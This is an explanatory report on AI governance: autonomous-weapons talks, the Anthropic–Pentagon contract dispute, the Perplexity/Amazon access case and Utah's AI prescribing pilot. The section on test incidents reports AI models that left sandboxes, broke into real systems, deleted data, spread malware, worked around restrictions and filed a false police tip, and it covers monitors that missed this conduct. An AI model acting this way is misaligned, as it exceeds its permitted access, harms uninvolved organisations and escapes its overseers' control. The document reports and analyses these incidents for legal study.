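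Technical limits have held autonomy back. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting could capture "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited in the same article, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven was right less than 30 per cent of the time. AI has improved greatly since then, so these figures may be out of date. If armed forces keep a person involved only because the software performs badly, they will have less reason to do so as it improves.

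### How the Geneva text weakened

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts specific kinds of weapons. They make decisions by consensus, so in practice a single state can block one. The convention's review conference of 16 to 21 November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules.

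Most participating governments wanted to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort, according to Jurist. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

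Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the drafts through the week from a position sympathetic to a treaty:

| Time | Proposed task | What became weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" | The commitment to negotiate a treaty |
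| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law | The promise of new rules |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The commitment to a wholly binding text |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any statement that the text would be binding |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions |

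Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The majority kept making concessions to get Russia and the United States to agree, but each concession removed part of what the majority wanted. Under the final version, a group of government experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, so any of them can still block a binding text.

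Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". That description has some basis, since the experts' previous task, set in 2023, was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and they are now allowed to write the instrument itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

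### Bargaining over weapons already in use

Delay favors states that already use autonomous weapons. These states can keep using the weapons while the experts meet, so they lose little if the talks fail, but states that want a ban get nothing until the talks succeed. Under a consensus rule, this gives states that use the weapons a strong reason to wait and states that want a ban a reason to accept weaker wording.

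The use of these weapons also changes what governments would give up under a ban. If nobody owns a weapon, they give up only a future option, but once armies have bought thousands of drones and trained with them, they would lose equipment they rely on. Delegates are then likely to define the banned weapons in ways that exclude existing systems. Russia's argument that present law is sufficient also becomes more convenient for those using the weapons, because they can claim that their attacks were lawful, and other governments seldom have the records to prove otherwise.

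The talks still restrain the legal effect of this conduct, because a government that publicly calls for new limits can hardly be said to accept the practice silently. With 98 governments making that call, general agreement on a permissive reading of the law is implausible. But if supporters of a treaty say that no existing rule restricts autonomous weapons, a state that uses them can quote this as evidence that its conduct is lawful. Supporters can avoid this by arguing, as Human Rights Watch does for AI in general, that states should clarify how existing law applies and add rules where it falls short.

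A disaster during the talks could shift the bargaining in the other direction. Perez had expected Minab to push states towards specific rules for military AI, but concluded that the war's other dangers, especially the nuclear risk, had overshadowed it. The conference's result months later gives little reason to revise that judgment. Løvold argues that governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention. A majority could write a stricter text there without Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined.

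Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Maven and Lavender, because a person formally approves their targets. By June 2026, the UN General Assembly had arranged only informal exchanges about such systems among governments, companies and other groups. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

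## How company contracts set limits on military AI

For a time, some of the most specific limits on how the US military could use Claude, the language model inside Maven, were in the terms of use of its supplier, Anthropic. There was no treaty, and the Pentagon's own directive contained little on targeting software. Anthropic had ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 the company refused to drop these exclusions, and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to cut it off from all military business.

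### How a usage policy works as a rule

A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a product. The supplier drafts it, and a large customer can bargain over it. Once it is part of a contract, it binds the customer even where no statute or treaty covers the conduct. But no legislature debates it, and the public may never see it. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

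Contractual limits on military AI are hard to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's policy for military users as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or directly see how the department used the model. The military version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring system cannot block anything. The company would probably learn of a breach only if a contractor, a journalist or the department revealed it.

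If a supplier discovers a breach, its main remedy is to end the contract. That stops future use under it, but the supplier loses a customer. A government that dislikes a restriction can also wait for the contract to expire or buy from a competitor.

### The dispute over two exclusions

The restrictions caused little trouble at first. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won awards in the same round (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

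That autumn the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give the department's three million staff access to AI models. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. His AI strategy memorandum committed the department to "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend.

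In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave different reasons for excluding fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He objected to surveillance on the grounds of democratic values and a gap in the law. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

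Amodei published this statement on 26 February. Two days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that its product was essential.

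On the afternoon of 27 February, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The war on Iran began the next day, while Claude was still in use.

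The formal designation, dated 3 March, was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Congress had written the law behind it for cases where "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 4 March, however, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new draft contract.

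### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. It filed one in the federal district court in northern California and the other directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that reviews exclusions under a 2018 law on supply chain security.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its authority under the supply chain statute. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or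 shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction, but she did not require the Pentagon to buy from it.

The Washington court sided with the government. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found the department "had ample support" for treating the continued integration of Claude as a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk covered Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

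On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in the second half of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

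As of early December 2026, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law. The California ruling goes against the wider ban on federal use and the attempt to stop contractors from having any dealings with Anthropic. The two courts also disagree about the Constitution, since Lin found a breach of free speech and the Washington majority found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits.

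The Pentagon has since cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the transfer of classified work was nearly complete. The company's break with the government as a whole is less complete. Lin cites press reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

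### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes the main clauses of its contract and names three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's exclusions, but OpenAI protects them by different means.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
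|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses that the policy does not prohibit | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of such weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot reach | Only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safeguards |
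| What the supplier can check | Nothing directly | Output of its own filters, and what its security-cleared staff see |

Anthropic's wording is stricter on weapons, but OpenAI is better able to detect violations. OpenAI argues that its model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on board and the contract allows only cloud use. The cloud-only limit is a real obstacle in places like Ukraine, where jamming cuts radio links, but it matters less for software that ranks targets at a headquarters with a good connection.

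Less is public about the limits that Google and xAI accepted. Google's Gemini was the first of the three current models on GenAI.mil, and xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined it on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The other suppliers have probably agreed to some version of "any lawful use", since the department had demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions for this portal. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, but his statement does not show which technical safeguards those vendors kept.

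Companies had been loosening their policies for two years before the dispute. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on developing weapons. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and in February 2025 Google withdrew a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic also loosened its terms for the military. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so only the two exclusions remained from a longer list.

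### What "any lawful use" permits

The phrase adds no limit, because the department has to obey the law whatever its contracts say. Defense One explains that a use of AI therefore has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, with no higher standard for machines.

The phrase also ties the contract to the government's reading of the law. Suppose a company signed such a contract in August 2025, and an officer wanted to use its model to find everyone within three contacts of a known cartel member so that the military could attack their boats. Government lawyers would probably have refused, because smugglers were criminal suspects whom the Coast Guard arrested. In September the Justice Department approved the boat strikes, and its view of the law binds the whole executive branch. The government would now consider the same request lawful even though the contract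 had not changed, and the company might not know that its model had a new use.

A fixed exclusion does not change in this way, but it helps only if it covers the relevant conduct. Anthropic's two exclusions would not have stopped the officer, since a person would approve each strike and the targets would mostly be foreigners. The exclusions also did not prevent the use of Claude to propose targets in Iran. During that war, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belong to the military and that the company was proud of its support for operational planning.

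In principle, a supplier could argue that "lawful" means what a court would hold, whatever the department believes. To do so, it would have to learn how the department had used its system, sue its customer and probably overcome secrecy claims. The government's reading will usually prevail because nobody is in a position to challenge it.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot loosen the terms. The published clauses support this only in part. They cite Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control bars the model from directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", without specifying the date of those rules. If the Pentagon repealed such a policy, OpenAI could argue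 that the old one still applies, and the Pentagon could reply that no policy now requires human control. Even the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve every target.

The surveillance clause is firmer. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on 2 March that rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially bought data. If Amodei is right that the law allows such purchases, the Pentagon accepted a limit stricter than the law within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on one. A government lawyer might answer that the clause adds nothing to existing law because it opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws". The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for data on Americans that the military gathers while looking for something else. The Decoder concludes that the phrase "all lawful use" leaves plenty of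 "wiggle room".

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's first argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor who can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions. A commander would not want to depend on such a call. Refusals have also disrupted ordinary government work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable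 access.

Anthropic never disputed that the military makes military decisions. It argued that a supplier may decline to sell for purposes it considers unsafe or wrong, and that the customer may then buy elsewhere. It repeatedly offered to help the department change suppliers. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that if a model does not meet the government's needs, the government "can just not buy it" (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Suppliers also know things about their products that customers do not, including how and when those products fail.

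These arguments conflict less than they appear to. Accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms, but not for making contractors avoid the company in unrelated work. A supplier's right to refuse is a good argument against compelling it, but public policy needs a firmer basis because a company can rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes. Since 2024, commercial pressure appears to have mostly led companies to loosen their limits.

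The two exclusions should also be considered separately. Whether a model is reliable enough to select targets is partly a technical question, so a supplier's test results should count for a lot. If the department disagrees, it can run its own tests. How much the state may learn about its citizens is a political question on which Anthropic has no special authority. But the government is not a neutral judge either, because it would be conducting the surveillance. Congress could settle the question by regulating the purchase of personal data, which would make the contract clause much less important.

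### From contracts to state practice

Unlike a company's refusal, Hegseth's memorandum is state practice. It is public evidence that the United States wants no limits on military AI beyond existing law, but it is weak evidence of *opinio juris* because Hegseth did not say what the law permits in any particular case.

Contracts influence practice mainly by limiting what officers can do day to day. If a model refuses a request, the officer has to find another way or give up, and over time the unit learns what it can ask for. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon requested a tool with "minimal refusal rates", so it evidently sees this effect. A refusal rate, much like the firing modes of the Patriot, is a technical setting that few people outside the project will debate. If military models rarely refuse, officers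 may come to treat any answer the software gives as acceptable.

One company's limits restrain an armed force only while the force has no good substitute for that company's product. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude in classified work, and there is no sign that it gave up a planned use in the process. An exclusion shared by all the leading suppliers would be harder to avoid, and the industry has some common ground. OpenAI wrote that several other laboratories generally share its red lines, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. But companies that share a principle still compete for the same contracts, and the designation made refusal riskier. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

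## How civilian AI agents test the law on computer access and reasonable care

International law gives no direct weight to how companies behave, but domestic courts treat it differently. American judges often look at what people and businesses ordinarily do when deciding whether a business was careless, whether the police needed a warrant or whether someone had permission to use a computer. A company that puts AI agents into wide use can therefore help shape the rules that will apply to it, even if no government endorses what the agents do.

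### Where domestic law looks to common practice

Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care, and the usual practice of a trade is evidence of what is reasonable. The best-known American case on the limits of that evidence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, the tugs Montrose and T.J. Hooper were towing coal barges up the east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard a storm warning by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers, and most tug companies did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable because a receiver was cheap and fairly reliable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

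Evidence of custom therefore hurts a defendant who falls below it more than it helps one who follows it. A tug owner who lacks equipment that every competitor carries will struggle to show reasonable care, but an owner who carries the same equipment as competitors may still lose. Medicine is a partial exception, because many American courts have let doctors' customary practice define reasonable care.

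One test in privacy law depends even more directly on common practice. In 1992 federal agents pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's house in Oregon and detected heat from the lamps he used to grow marijuana. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held five to four that this was a search and presumptively required a warrant, because the camera was "not in general public use" and revealed details of a home that police could once have learned only by going inside. If such cameras became common household items, the same scan might no longer count as a search, even though nobody had decided to give the police more power. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens called the public-use criterion "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment spreads.

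The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" but doesn't define authorization. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that courts have to rely on shared understandings of what is allowed, as they do for trespass on land. Customers can enter an open shop without an invitation, for example, but they understand that the stockroom is private even if it's unlocked. On the web, Kerr would let anyone visit a public page but treat bypassing a password check as trespass.

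American courts have moved in a similar direction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes two of the main rulings. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to use certain files does not break the law by using them for an improper purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that collecting public data from a website is not access without authorization.

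### Growing before the law catches up

Some companies set out to make a practice common before anyone can stop it. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), by the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, describes businesses for which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Such a company starts in a legal grey area or breaks a rule, tries to grow "too big to ban", and then asks its customers to defend it. When New York's mayor proposed limiting Uber's growth in 2015, the company added a feature to its app that showed riders the long waits they could expect under the limit, and the city dropped the plan.

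The strategy works by making enforcement politically riskier. A politician who bans a service with 2,000 customers annoys few voters, but could lose an election by banning it once it has two million customers and thousands of drivers, even though the legal arguments may be the same. Pollman and Barry think the strategy suits well-funded businesses with popular products, especially when they challenge state or local rules and can fight in politics instead of in court.

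It doesn't always produce a lasting change. New York capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles in 2018, when Uber was much larger than it had been in 2015. But by then few people were asking whether the service should exist, and the city was regulating how much of it to allow.

A company that objects to an AI agent using its website can respond faster than a city, which has to pass a rule and enforce it. The company can rewrite its terms and try to block the agent the same day.

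### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can find and buy products for a user. The assistant sends screenshots of a page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. The user's own browser then contacts the shop. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

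Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from the protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August, becoming the first federal appeals court to apply the Act to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

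The ruling depends on who accessed Amazon's computers. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court called the assistant a tool, "however advanced" it may be. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the shopper accessed the site with the assistant's help, so Perplexity had probably not broken the law. The court therefore did not need to decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the website's owner objects. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court had held a company liable for working through users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The new ruling distinguishes that case without overruling it.

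Common use did influence the reasoning, though. If the criminal statute covered Perplexity, it might also cover its users, and the judges didn't want to criminalise people for shopping with an AI browser. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, links this concern to how quickly people have adopted the technology. At a hearing in June, one judge worried about "unintended consequences", according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The judges also wrote in their opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). If only a few people had used such agents, the judges would probably have worried less about criminalising them.

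But the judges also wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws and noted that Amazon may still regulate its users through its terms of service. Courts can enforce such terms. LinkedIn lost the hacking argument against hiQ on appeal but then won on its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

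Amazon has since changed its approach in the same way. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place despite another attempt by Amazon to overturn it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. In its August ruling, the court assumed that those servers had no direct contact with Amazon's, so evidence of such contact could revive the hacking claim. The case is back in the district court, and no court has yet decided whether Perplexity broke Amazon's terms.

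The evening before it filed the new complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who used Muse on Amazon's store saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was breaking conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta, which had declined a request to exclude Amazon from the service, says Muse cannot see passwords or payment details.

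An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison favours Amazon, because a delivery app is a separate business that takes orders. Perplexity's assistant works inside the customer's browser, and shops do not normally choose which browser their customers use. Amazon also has a commercial reason to object, since agents bypass the personalised pages where it displays products.

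In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman finds no easy answer. If every website could make its preferences legally binding, people would risk liability whenever they visited a site without checking its terms. But Amazon stated its wishes very clearly, and website owners need some power to exclude visitors to stop hostile attacks. Goldman also points out that if Perplexity is cleared, its users may be sued instead.

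Perplexity partly fits Pollman and Barry's description. It released a product after an explicit refusal and called Amazon's lawsuit bullying, a familiar appeal to public opinion. It is harder to show that changing the law was a significant part of its business plan, because Perplexity could plausibly believe that helping a customer shop was already lawful.

### AI models that entered real systems during tests

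In July 2026, companies began to disclose unplanned incidents in which their AI models had entered other organisations' computer systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

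The two organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. In one incident the model copied user data in bulk and deleted records. In another it released a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

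Other companies had similar cases. Meta confirmed one intrusion, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's models entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in tests where it had deliberately given models internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 attempts to hack outsiders in those tests.

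On 9 October Anthropic reported less severe conduct on ordinary websites, including some run by American government agencies. Most cases involved what it calls "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction when it should stop. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test that had it carry out tasks on random web pages. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, giving personal data and buying things, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

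### The response to the incidents

The companies handled most of the response themselves. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It notified the three organisations four days later and published its account on 30 July. After the October findings, it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It also gave METR, an independent AI evaluator, wide access to records and staff for an investigation of the four intrusions.

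In July Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also disregarded good evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Officials reacted mildly by comparison. Anthropic briefed the White House on the October cases that involved government agencies, and notified each agency. The Philadelphia police, who first heard of the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after it arrived, called the delay "unacceptable". They also demanded that technology companies prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). By early December 2026, no prosecution over the intrusions or the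 tip, and no lawsuit by an affected organisation, appears to have become public.

One likely reason is that the relevant crimes require intent. Perplexity's defence, that a customer was using the site, would not help a company whose own test machines contacted the victim directly, but a prosecutor would still have to show that a person or company meant to enter the victim's computer. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that a model is a tool and cannot be the offender, and the people who ran these tests thought the models were offline. A charge of filing a false police report would raise the same difficulty, because no person knew about the tip when the model sent it. The British tests are less clear, because the testers chose to connect the models to the internet, although that is not the same as intending them to attack someone.

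### What reasonable care may now require

A negligence claim doesn't require intent, so it is the more natural remedy for someone whom an AI agent has harmed by accident. Learned Hand later offered a formula for such cases in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which was also about a barge. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm without it, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

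B < P × L

Suppose it costs an AI company $50,000 a year to check that its test environments are sealed. Without the check, there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an intrusion that costs outsiders $4 million. The expected loss is $80,000, so skipping the check is negligent. If the probability were 1 per cent, the expected loss would be $40,000 and the check would cost more than it saved.

Disclosures affect the second number in this calculation. Early in 2026, a company could have argued that nobody expected a model to attack strangers during a test. That argument is much weaker after the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The incidents were rare per test. In Anthropic's first review, only about one run in 23,500 led to an intrusion, six in total. But a company that does hundreds of thousands of runs should expect even rare failures.

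The revised explanation also affects what reasonable care requires. If the only fault was an open network connection, reasonable care means checking connections. If models also tend to continue despite signs that they are doing real harm, it probably includes training, testing and monitoring them for that tendency. Anthropic had described milder forms of this behaviour in earlier reports on its models, which would make it harder to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

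Courts would also ask which precautions were available, as Hand did with radio receivers. Anthropic wrote in July that checking the connections beforehand and watching the test logs in real time could have revealed the problem sooner. By September it had new monitors that reliably blocked this kind of conduct as it happened. A monitor that only reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one of the worst incidents, because that reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. A company that relied only on such after-the-fact monitors could therefore be careless even if it followed a common practice.

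American rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using later safety improvements to prove that earlier conduct was negligent. Anthropic's suspension of internet access would therefore not be evidence that it was negligent over the July tip. But if most leading companies adopt the same precaution, a company that ignores it next year will have to explain why. If companies instead restore access with weak monitoring and all treat occasional intrusions as a normal part of testing, they will create a custom of their own, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a judge could still reject that custom.

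The victims would face practical obstacles, however. Many American courts do not award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and an organisation that never noticed an intrusion may have trouble proving a loss. Spam filters caught the Philadelphia tip, so the police lost little beyond the time they spent investigating it. If victims accept an apology and help with repairs, no judge will decide what care the company owed them.

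### Permission before use in Utah

Utah dealt with AI prescribing in the reverse order. On 5 October 2026 a pilot that the state had approved began to allow an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes how human oversight loosens:

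| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample |

Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. New prescriptions go further because no doctor has yet chosen the drug for that patient.

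The stages give the state evidence before it allows the system more independence, but 100 patients is a small sample. If the system makes no serious mistake in 100 independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, because a system with that rate would get through 100 cases without a serious mistake roughly one time in 20. After 500 cases without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. The state may reasonably accept that uncertainty for acne creams, but a drug with dangerous side effects would need much longer stages.

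Doctors who approve every prescription could also get into the habit of trusting the system too readily, as the Patriot crews did, especially after 90 correct answers in a row. Unlike the crews, doctors in the pilot programme have time as a safeguard, since acne rarely requires a decision within seconds.

This kind of permission is far easier to arrange for a licensed activity. Prescribing medicine without authority was already illegal, so the company had to ask before it started. Nobody needs a licence to release a shopping agent, and no single official could have granted Perplexity access to every website its users might visit. Prior permission makes patients wait for a useful service while the state decides, but a later court can see exactly what the state allowed and on what conditions.

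### AI agents in state cyber operations

States also use AI agents to enter computers without permission, and the law on that is less settled. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025), and its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes it as "a fundamental shift". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further cyber operations that the company disrupted up to August 2026.

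Governments agree that states are sovereign over their territory, but disagree about whether a foreign state breaks international law just by entering a computer there. Jeremy Wright, then the British Attorney General, said in 2018 that he saw no separate rule against this. He thought a cyber operation had to amount to something like coercive interference in a state's affairs before it breached the ban on intervention. France took a much stricter position in 2019 and treats some penetrations of its systems as violations of sovereignty. General international law does not clearly prohibit spying either.

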